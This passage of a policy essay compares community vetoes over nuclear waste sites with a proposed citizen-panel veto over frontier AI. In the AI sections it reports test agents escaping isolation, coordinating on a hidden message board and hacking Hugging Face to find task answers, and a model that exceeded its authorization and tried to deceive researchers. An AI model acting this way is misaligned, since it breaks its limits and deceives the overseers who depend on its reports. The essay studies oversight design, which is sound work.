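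In 1987 Congress dropped the other candidate sites and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. President George W. Bush recommended the site in February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn filed Nevada's disapproval in April. The House voted 306 to 117 in May to override the disapproval, the Senate followed in July, and Bush signed the resolution that month.

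Nevada then held two of the 435 seats in the House and two of the 100 in the Senate. Most of the other members voting on its objection represented states that wanted to get rid of their spent fuel, so they had a reason to override it.

The override still didn't produce a repository. In 2004 Nevada won a court ruling against the radiation standard for the site, and it later filed more than 200 objections to the licence application. Harry Reid, one of its senators, became Senate majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the work. Nevada's legal challenges and influence in the Senate had little to do with its formal veto. A less determined state, or one without a powerful senator, might have had the waste by now.

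### Cumbria and the right to withdraw

In Britain, the government invited communities to volunteer to host nuclear waste and promised they could withdraw. Two districts in Cumbria, Copeland and Allerdale, took part in early talks, as did the county council. By agreement, the search for a site would continue in a district only if both the district and the county wanted it to. In January 2013 Copeland's executive voted to go on, but the county's cabinet voted 7 to 3 to stop, and the search in Cumbria ended.

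A poll the year before had found support of 68% in Copeland and 53% across the county. The county's leaders doubted the geology, worried about the reputation of the Lake District, and wanted Parliament to put the right of withdrawal into law before they went any further. The result can be read as a wider community protecting itself or as a county cabinet blocking a district that wanted the project, depending on which group of people one thinks was entitled to decide.

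In its next policy, in 2014, the government said that no one level of local government should be able to prevent the others from taking part. Under the version it adopted for England in 2018, the main councils in a local partnership can withdraw at any time until a final test of public support. This test is a referendum, a consultation or a representative poll of residents in the proposed host area. The developer can't apply for permission to build unless the result is favourable.

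A right of withdrawal gives a community more chances to react to new information than Östhammar's single vote. Lincolnshire County Council used this right in June 2025, after the developer had shifted its attention from a disused gas terminal on the coast to farmland inland. The search in Lincolnshire then stopped.

### Canadian companies that promised to accept a no

A community can also hold a veto because a developer promised it one. In 2013 Ontario Power Generation, a company owned by the province, said it wouldn't build a repository for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste beside Lake Huron without the support of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. The site lay on the nation's traditional territory. The nearby municipality favoured the project, and a federal review panel recommended it in 2015. In January 2020 the nation's members voted against the repository by 1,058 to 170, and the company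 gave up the site.

This is the clearest case here of a company keeping a costly promise to accept a refusal. The promise was easier to keep because the waste could stay in surface storage while the company looked for another solution, and because the company could still earn its income from selling electricity.

Canada's search for a site for its spent nuclear fuel rested on a similar promise. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear power producers set up, began looking for an informed and willing host in 2010, and 22 communities expressed interest. By 2024 two areas in Ontario were left. In South Bruce, 51.2% voted yes in an October referendum, a margin of 78 votes. In the northwest, the township of Ignace agreed to host the site in July, and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation did so in November. The organisation chose the northwestern site on 28 November.

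Wabigoon Lake stressed that its members had agreed to further study and hadn't approved construction. The nation has its own process for assessing construction, so it could still refuse later.

### Consent on indigenous peoples' land

Wabigoon Lake differed from a local council because Indigenous peoples often held their land before the state existed, and many claim their own right to decide what happens on it. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, expresses this through *free, prior and informed consent*. The consent must be voluntary and informed, and it must come before the project starts.

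Governments and indigenous organisations disagree over whether the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives indigenous peoples a veto. Article 19 requires states to consult them, through their own representative institutions, "in order to obtain" their consent before adopting laws or measures that may affect them. Article 32 uses the same words for projects on their land. A government can argue that this wording requires it to seek consent sincerely but does not forbid it to proceed if it fails to get it. Articles 10 and 29 are stricter. Article 10 rules out relocating people without their consent, and Article 29 requires states to prevent the storage of hazardous materials on indigenous land without it.

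In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, denied that Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives a general veto. But he thought that consent becomes more important as the effect on a people grows, and that a state must have it in cases like relocation and hazardous waste. Indigenous advocates object that consent means little if the state may proceed after a refusal. But Article 46 allows necessary and lawful limits on the Declaration's rights, and the Declaration isn't a binding treaty.

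In *Saramaka People v Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on logging and mining concessions that Suriname had granted in Saramaka territory without the people's agreement. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the forest along the Suriname River. The court allowed some concessions, provided that the Saramaka took part effectively and shared the benefits, and that an independent assessment of the effects came first. For large projects with a major impact on the territory, it held that the state must also obtain the people's free, prior and informed consent, according to their customs.

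More than a decade later, Suriname still hadn't given the Saramaka collective legal title to their land. They are in roughly the same position as Ana, whose visitor was strong enough to push past her, because going ahead without their consent was forbidden but they couldn't count on anyone to stop it.

In *Haida Nation v British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a government must consult an indigenous group whenever it knows of a possible right that its decision might harm, but that the group has no veto while its claim remains unproven. The province had let a forestry licence change hands on islands that the Haida had long claimed. The duty may require anything from notice and discussion to a change in the government's plans, depending on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the effect. The court also held that the duty falls on the government, so the forestry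 company, Weyerhaeuser, owed the Haida no consultation.

The court decided a companion case on the same day. The Taku River Tlingit opposed a road to a mine through their territory. The judges let the province's approval stand because it had met its duty by consulting the Tlingit for more than three years, even though they still objected.

In February 2025, Canada's Federal Court ruled that the nuclear regulator should have considered the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples when it consulted Kebaowek First Nation about a nuclear waste disposal site at Chalk River, Ontario. The judge said the Declaration did not give the First Nation a veto, but ordered further talks aimed at reaching agreement. The company running the site appealed.

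### How a veto changes the bargaining

A veto lets a community bargain for compensation. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving a repository to the next-best site would cost the developer €300 million, and that residents regard hosting it as equivalent to losing €50 million. If they hold a veto, any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off. If they have only a right to be heard, the developer need offer no more than delay and criticism would cost it, perhaps €10 million, which leaves the residents €40 million worse off. If residents put the burden at €400 million and hold a veto, the developer goes elsewhere, because moving costs less than compensating them.

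The real cases fit this fairly well. Eurajoki negotiated for two years before it voted. In 2009 SKB and its owners agreed to support development in both Swedish candidate municipalities and to give three-quarters of the value to the one that didn't get the repository. South Bruce would have received about C$418 million over 138 years.

Communities with a veto can also insist on information, because they can refuse until they get it. Swedish municipalities could pay for their own scrutiny of SKB's plans from a fund financed by the reactor owners. The Swedish government's *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* deals with long-term funding for both municipalities and voluntary groups. An advisory panel can also ask for documents and experts, but it has less to offer in return.

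Vetoes also don't always block projects. Finland and Sweden, which gave municipalities strong vetoes, have gone further in building repositories for spent nuclear fuel than the United States, where Congress overrode Nevada's veto. I wouldn't make too much of this comparison, since it covers only three countries, and the two Nordic host communities already had reactors and many residents who trusted the industry. But it is still evidence against the claim that nobody would accept a serious hazard if they were allowed to refuse.

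### Payment, neighbours and rewritten rules

Compensation is the most common reason to doubt a yes vote. South Bruce's payments would have been about C$3 million a year, or about C$500 for each of its roughly 6,000 residents. The referendum was decided by 78 votes, so the payments could easily have changed the result. A poor town may accept a danger that a rich one would refuse, and people can reasonably doubt how free that choice is.

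But offering nothing would be worse, since the host bears a burden for the whole country. A community that already depends on the developer is more worrying. Eurajoki's 1995 agreement with TVO was meant to keep tax revenue stable for the municipality and local decision-making smooth for the company. A council in that position may fear losing what it has, and that fear puts more pressure on it than an offer of something new. The Swedish arrangement reduced the problem by paying the unsuccessful candidate more.

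In a 2008 postal survey in Eurajoki, women and less advantaged residents were more likely to oppose the repository than men and more prosperous residents. This is also some evidence against the idea that poverty leads people to consent to such projects. But the survey came eight years after the council's vote, so it can't show who persuaded the council.

Neighbours usually get no veto. The municipalities around Eurajoki received Posiva's report and gave statements, but only Eurajoki could veto the project. In Canada, Ignace agreed to host a site about 40 kilometres away, while Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is on its territory too, went to court because the waste organisation hadn't treated it as a host. Giving everyone nearby a veto would be fairer to them, but it would also let one council overrule several others, as happened in Cumbria.

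Finally, whoever grants a veto can usually change it. The clearest example is the British government's new policy after Cumbria's refusal, though the government had a fair reason to stop one council from speaking for all the councils. In June 2026 Sweden's parliament changed the permit rules for uranium. The American Nuclear Society's *A flurry of nuclear developments in Sweden* (2026) quotes District Metals, a mining company that stands to gain from the change, as welcoming the end of the municipal veto on uranium extraction.

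Sweden has been less hostile to the veto over nuclear facilities. The Swedish government's March 2026 bill, *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar*, proposed that the government could approve a facility at an early stage if it had first adopted a plan for the area. An earlier draft let the government adopt the plan only if the municipalities concerned endorsed it.

Finland has kept the host municipality's veto but changed when it applies. Under the new Nuclear Energy Act, in the Finnish Parliament's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026), a company needs the municipality's support before it can apply for a construction licence. The government will make its decision in principle earlier, without settling the site. Parliament voted on Olkiluoto, but under the new law it will only receive a report on decisions in principle. The law is due to take effect on 1 January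 2027.

The City of Loviisa, which also has a nuclear plant, backed Eurajoki's demand that municipalities should have to agree at the earlier stage whenever the site is already known. Their worry is understandable, because a council will find it harder to refuse a project that the government has already declared good for the country, but a council that votes later will know more. The Finnish Parliament's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), a committee report on the bill, notes that a municipality can also block a plant through its control of local planning.

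### Differences from frontier AI

In all the nuclear cases, the developer needed a particular site. When Malå refused, SKB left and Malå no longer faced the danger. A town can refuse a data centre, but the company can build it elsewhere, and the town is still exposed to whatever the company trains there. Even a country that refused a frontier model would still face the risk from one in another country.

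Refusals were also easier to respect when developers had alternatives. Posiva had three other suitable sites, and Ontario Power Generation could leave its waste where it was. A company told not to release its best AI model may have no alternative worth nearly as much. If its government had an exception like Sweden's, officials could argue that the model was urgent for the nation and irreplaceable, so the override might apply in the case where people most wanted the veto.

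The possible harm from AI is also different. A leaking repository could poison Östhammar's groundwater and make land there unusable, but engineers can estimate roughly where and how fast the material would travel. Paying the host community makes sense because most of the people who bear the risk live nearby and would still be alive to use the money. No payment to one community could compensate everyone whom a global catastrophe might kill.

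In one respect, a veto over AI would be easier to justify than one over nuclear waste. Spent fuel already exists, so a country that refuses every repository still has to store it somewhere. If people refuse a dangerous model before anyone trains it, they lose its benefits, which may be large, but they have no existing hazard to manage.

Almost all of these vetoes belonged to an elected council or to a people with institutions of its own. Eurajoki's councillors could bargain for years, sign agreements and lose their seats if voters disliked the result. The Saugeen Ojibway put the question to their own members. A panel chosen by lottery has no such institutions, and no treasury to receive compensation. The nuclear cases are good evidence that ordinary communities can handle a power to refuse, but much weaker evidence that 100 strangers could hold that power for everyone else.

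## What an effective power to refuse frontier AI would require

People can have the right to refuse a danger and still be unable to keep it away, as the Saramaka were. The right alone may be enough for consent, but anyone exposed to a catastrophe also wants the refusal to work. An AI company could accept a panel's refusal of a model and still leave the public in almost as much danger, for example by using the model only internally or by releasing a closely related one a month later.

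Failed consultations and the disputes over nuclear waste suggest seven conditions that a working power of refusal would have to meet.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- |
| The system stays unbuilt or unreleased unless the panel approves, and refusing is one of the answers on offer | The company goes ahead because nobody asked, or the panel only chooses between ways of going ahead |
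| The panel decides before the danger begins | The accident happens while the panel is still waiting for its question |
| The panel sees evidence that the developer did not select | The members approve the company's description of the system, and the description is wrong |
| Nobody can override a refusal, or only in public and at some cost | Officials set refusals aside as a matter of routine |
| The convenor cannot keep asking until it hears yes | One mistaken approval outweighs several refusals |
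| A panel can take an approval back | The company goes on citing it after the facts have changed |
| Someone independent checks that the company obeys, and can punish it if it doesn't | The refusal lasts only as long as obeying it is convenient |

### When nobody gives an answer

A panel may deadlock, run out of time or never meet. If a company may release its model whenever the panel gives no answer, it has a reason to encourage these failures. The European Union's AI Act allows release by default. The European Commission, which enforces the Act on developers of the most advanced models, explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that these developers must notify it and must assess and reduce serious risks. But they don't need a licence, so they can release a model unless the Commission steps in.

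A panel also needs a fair way to count refusals. Suppose 40 of its 100 members vote to release a model now, 35 to wait a year, and 25 never to release it. The company could truthfully announce that immediate release was the most popular answer, although 60 members voted against it. A release should therefore require votes from a majority of the whole panel, however many kinds of refusal are on the ballot.

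### Deciding before the danger begins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release, so a panel with a veto only over releases would have had no say over that model.

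OpenAI was testing the model on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and agents stuck on these began looking for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet through a service for installing software, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face looking for solutions. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to an independent review described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

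A panel would have to decide before training. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet. Even a veto over internal testing would have come too late to prevent this.

Before training, though, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do. The panel could decide in stages, as Finland does with nuclear plants. It would first judge the size of the planned model and the precautions around it, then review test results before the company used the model widely inside its own business, and again before release. The drawback for the company would be uncertainty. With an independent 90% chance of approval at each stage, it would pass all three only 73% of the time.

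European law gives little support for a veto this early. According to the European Commission, the AI Act doesn't cover research, development and prototyping before a model goes on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act may apply once a company starts using a model internally, but accepts that it doesn't cover the training and experiments before that. The exemption for research doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. OpenAI's agents reached real servers, but only because their isolation failed, so it isn't clear that this would count as real-world testing.

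### Evidence that the developer did not select

A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation. Its leaders didn't know that another team had seen message board activity in late May, and didn't understand what the messages meant. The company closed some of the gaps and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board.

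If a panel had asked those leaders on 6 July whether the tests were safe, they could have said yes in good faith. Independent evidence is therefore necessary even when a developer is honest, because its managers may not know what has gone wrong.

After the attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the investigators noted it. A panel could rely on a report like this without seeing any secret code. But it would need investigators to have a right of access before any damage occurred, and these arrived afterwards, with the company's agreement.

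The Commission already has some of the necessary powers. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the AI Act it can demand a developer's documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and require access to the source code. He also warns that very few independent people are qualified for this work. Even a panel with excellent access might hear from the same few specialists, some of whom may hope to work for the companies later.

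### Overriding, asking again and taking approval back

Few governments would accept a refusal that they could never override. Officials could claim that the nation urgently needs almost any leading model, so a demanding override procedure is probably a better safeguard than a test of need. For example, the law could require a named minister to publish the panel's report and the reasons for rejecting it, wait 60 days, and then win a recorded vote in the legislature. Elected politicians would still make the final decision, and voters would know whom to hold responsible.

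A company can also get around a refusal by asking again, and repeated panels produce mistaken approvals even if each is honest. A rule that it may return only with a changed proposal would be easy to meet, because AI companies change their models all the time. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

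The episode is encouraging because it shows that a leading company can reject one of its own models because of its own tests, at some commercial cost. Nobody can therefore claim that the industry could never tolerate refusals. But if a panel had refused GPT-6.1, the company would have returned with GPT-6.2 in under two months. A refusal should therefore also cover later versions that pose the same danger. If the panel refused a model because it exceeded its instructions, the next version should stay off the market until independent tests show that it stays within them, and the next panel should read the earlier refusal.

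An approval also needs an end date, or at least a list of events that would reopen it, such as a serious accident or a new way to bypass the safeguards. The original panel will have disbanded by then, so the law would have to require a new one. Reopening an approval works while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. After the July attack, for example, OpenAI quarantined the *weights* of the model responsible, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run it. If a company publishes a model's weights, people download copies that nobody can take back. A panel that approved such a release could not undo it later, so it could reasonably ask for much stronger evidence first.

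### Promises from companies and powers in law

A company could immediately give a panel a veto by promising to obey its decisions. Ontario Power Generation made such a promise about nuclear waste and kept it. Anthropic's record with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, is less reassuring. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment.

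The commitment had always been conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its protections if competitors didn't match them. The company argued that if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind less careful developers. One executive said in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see more good in it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise a company won't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and began publishing fuller reports on risk.

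All of this may be fair to Anthropic and still be a problem for a panel that relies on a company's promise. A refusal hurts a company most when its rivals are moving ahead, so that is when it would most want to withdraw the panel's veto. A contract with a government that could sue to enforce the promise could make it harder to escape, but the company would have to be willing to sign.

Anthropic also said it made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could have forced the company to pause. A panel that met only after such a declaration might wait a long time. It would be safer to start the process based on something outsiders can measure, such as the amount of computing power a company plans to use.

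A legal power doesn't depend on a company's continued goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, *Article 93* of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Large fines back up the request. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls as a possibility "in extreme cases".

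A panel could be attached to this power. The Commission may use the power only "where necessary and appropriate", so it has to reach its own judgement and probably couldn't promise to obey a panel without a change in the law. It could already consult a panel and publish a reply. The panel would then be in a similar position to Oakland's privacy commission, which advises a council that can refuse. It would have to meet before the Commission settles with a developer. The Commission can negotiate first, make the developer's commitments binding, and declare that there are no further grounds for action, which would leave a later panel with nothing to refuse.

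The Commission has started enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but with few staff. The unit that evaluates these models had 36 people when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph cites a recommendation that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

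The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, this would exceed €9 billion. But a company can treat even a large fine as a cost of releasing a model. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion, which is worth paying if the release earns it €4 billion. The threat of having the model taken off the market is harder to budget for, though it applies to only one market.

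### Refusing a model and refusing the risk

If five developers each imposed an independent 0.5% chance of a global catastrophe over the next year (both figures are invented), the chance that all five would avoid a catastrophe would be 0.995 to the fifth power, or about 97.5%. The total risk would be about 2.5%.

| What happens | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| All five go ahead | 2.5% |
| A panel stops one, and the other four carry on as before | 2.0% |
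| A panel stops one, and the other four hurry to take its customers, which raises their risk to 0.65% each | 2.6% |
| All five keep their risk down to 0.2% each | 1.0% |
| A panel stops all five | 0% |

If a panel vetoes one of the five developers, four-fifths of the risk remains. The veto could increase the total risk if it led each of the other developers to take a risk of slightly more than 0.62%. These figures also assume that the risks are independent. If all five systems would fail together for the same reason, the total risk is only 0.5%, and stopping one developer does not reduce it.

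Approvals add up in the same way. Suppose five developers each convene a panel, and every panel would accept a total risk of up to 1%. Each panel considers only its own developer's 0.5% risk and approves it. The public then faces a total risk of 2.5%, which all five panels would have rejected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in current practice. Developers increasingly judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. If the baseline keeps rising, the total risk can rise too without anyone noticing.

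Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, though it says this hasn't happened yet. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. If that is right, a panel should be asked how much risk people will accept from all developers together, and its answer should bind every developer within reach.

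A veto over one company would still settle whether that company had permission to proceed. It doesn't gain a right to proceed just because four others are going ahead. Someone who cares mainly about authorization can therefore value a refusal that barely changes the odds of survival, while someone who cares mainly about survival will want a power that covers all five developers.

### Objections to a citizen veto

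Whether a panel with a veto would block everything, as critics might expect, depends heavily on the voting rule. If each of 100 members independently had a 90% chance of approving a system, a panel that needed unanimity would approve it about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that needed a two-thirds majority would almost always approve it. The number of panels matters too. If ten countries each had a panel with a veto, and each panel independently had an 80% chance of approving, all ten would approve only 11% of the time. A single international panel would avoid this problem, but it would be much harder to set up.

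A panel is less likely than a landowner or a host town to hold out for money, because its members receive a fixed payment and it has no treasury. But it might hold out for conditions such as better monitoring, which would often be a good use of a veto.

The more serious part of the objection is that a refusal can lead to deaths, for example by delaying a cure, and no voting rule removes this risk. A panel should hear from people who expect to benefit from the system as well as people who fear it, and it should be able to approve a narrower use. But not building by default is still a choice, and it is justified only if the danger is serious enough.

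AI companies also move much faster than panels do. A panel could spend four weekends on a model that the company replaces before the panel's report is printed. It would help if panels judged types of system rather than individual models. Anthropic makes a similar suggestion for safety analyses, which it thinks could cover a broad category of models. Emergencies need a different arrangement, because no panel could have met between an alert on a Saturday in June and the following Monday. Staff and regulators should be able to stop a system immediately without asking anyone. The panel's permission would be needed only to start a system, or to restart it after a serious incident. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests in July shows why restarting should require permission.

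Some evidence would be hard to share with the panel. A briefing on how a model could help someone build a biological weapon might itself be dangerous, and companies have legitimate trade secrets. Investigators with full access could read the sensitive material and report their conclusions, as METR's team did. The panel members would then have to trust the investigators, so they should at least have a say in choosing them. If a company claimed that even a summary was too dangerous to show anyone, the panel could treat that as a reason to refuse.

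A citizen panel can decide what should happen when experts disagree about a risk by a factor of a thousand, because that is a question about how cautious to be. Some people doubt that ordinary citizens could understand the evidence. Even if they can judge a measured risk, the measurements for frontier AI are themselves uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant historical data on losing control of an AI system. If some experts told a panel that the risk was 0.01% and others said 10%, the members couldn't work out who was right, but neither could a minister or a chief executive.

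The objection about rivals abroad is the hardest to answer. If a panel stops an American company, a Chinese company may take the lead, and Americans will still face the risk. A veto over market access partly avoids this problem because it applies to any developer that wants to sell in the country, wherever it is based, but it doesn't affect developers that don't want to sell there. A panel could make its refusal conditional on comparable limits abroad, but then a foreign government could cancel the refusal by declining to cooperate. Companies in every country can also make the same argument about their rivals, and if all of them accept it, none will stop. The solution is an agreement that each side can check, which was Landemore and Tang's reason for wanting an assembly as a witness. A national panel can make such an agreement more likely by showing that voters want one, but it can't replace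 the agreement.

A final objection is that a few hundred people chosen by lottery would be telling an elected government what to do. This objection would be strong if the panel gave itself a veto, but it is much weaker if a legislature creates the veto by an ordinary law, which it can then change or repeal. The panel would bind the company, and perhaps the ministers who deal with it, while the voters' representatives kept control of the rules. Requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature to override the panel would be harder to defend, since 100 citizens and a third of the legislature could then defeat everyone else.

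### Designs short of a veto

A *suspensive veto* delays a project for a fixed time, after which it may go ahead. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills this way for about a year. A company in this industry replaced a cancelled model within two months, so a six-month delay could outlast a model's commercial life. The delay would have to cover training as well as release, or the company would use the six months to build a larger model. It is most useful if someone uses the time, for example to run independent tests or negotiate with foreign rivals. But a refusal makes the project wrong only until the delay ends, so the panel's approval can authorize only an early start. The risk itself has to be authorized in some other way.

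In another design, the panel's verdict would trigger a public vote, either in the legislature or by referendum. Weatherill proposed something similar in South Australia after his citizens' jury rejected the nuclear waste plan. This answers the complaint that panels are unelected, since the public or its representatives make the final decision. Most versions would hold the vote only if the panel refused. That seems backwards, because a panel needs more authority to approve a risk than to block one. A referendum would also be slow, and companies could spend far more on the campaign than their critics could.

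A panel could instead set limits before any company asks for approval, and leave a regulator to apply them. Other dangerous industries already have explicit limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, which allows a chance of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight for failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. The regulator, rather than the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A panel could choose similar figures for AI, including a limit on the total risk from all developers.

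Setting limits in advance deals well with the objection about speed, because the panel can finish its work before the next model exists. It also prevents a company from wearing the panel down by returning with one model after another. The weak point is deciding whether a model exceeds the limit. AI companies mostly set limits on a model's capabilities, as a proxy for the probability of harm, and they measure those capabilities themselves. OpenAI's Critical level covers models that could, for instance, plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended computer system when given only a general goal. Its rules call for halting further development at that level until it has specified strong enough safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI placed its first model at this level on 1 September 2026. In late October it released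 a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all ChatGPT subscribers on several paid plans, with the protections it had built for the first.

This may have been safe, and it was consistent with the rules, which allow a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI wrote the limit, tested the model and judged the safeguards. If a panel had written the same limit and left the rest to the company, the result would probably have been the same. The panel would also have to decide who does the testing and what happens when nobody can estimate the risk. In aviation, a manufacturer that can't show its aircraft meets the standard doesn't get permission to fly it, and a panel could apply the same rule to AI.
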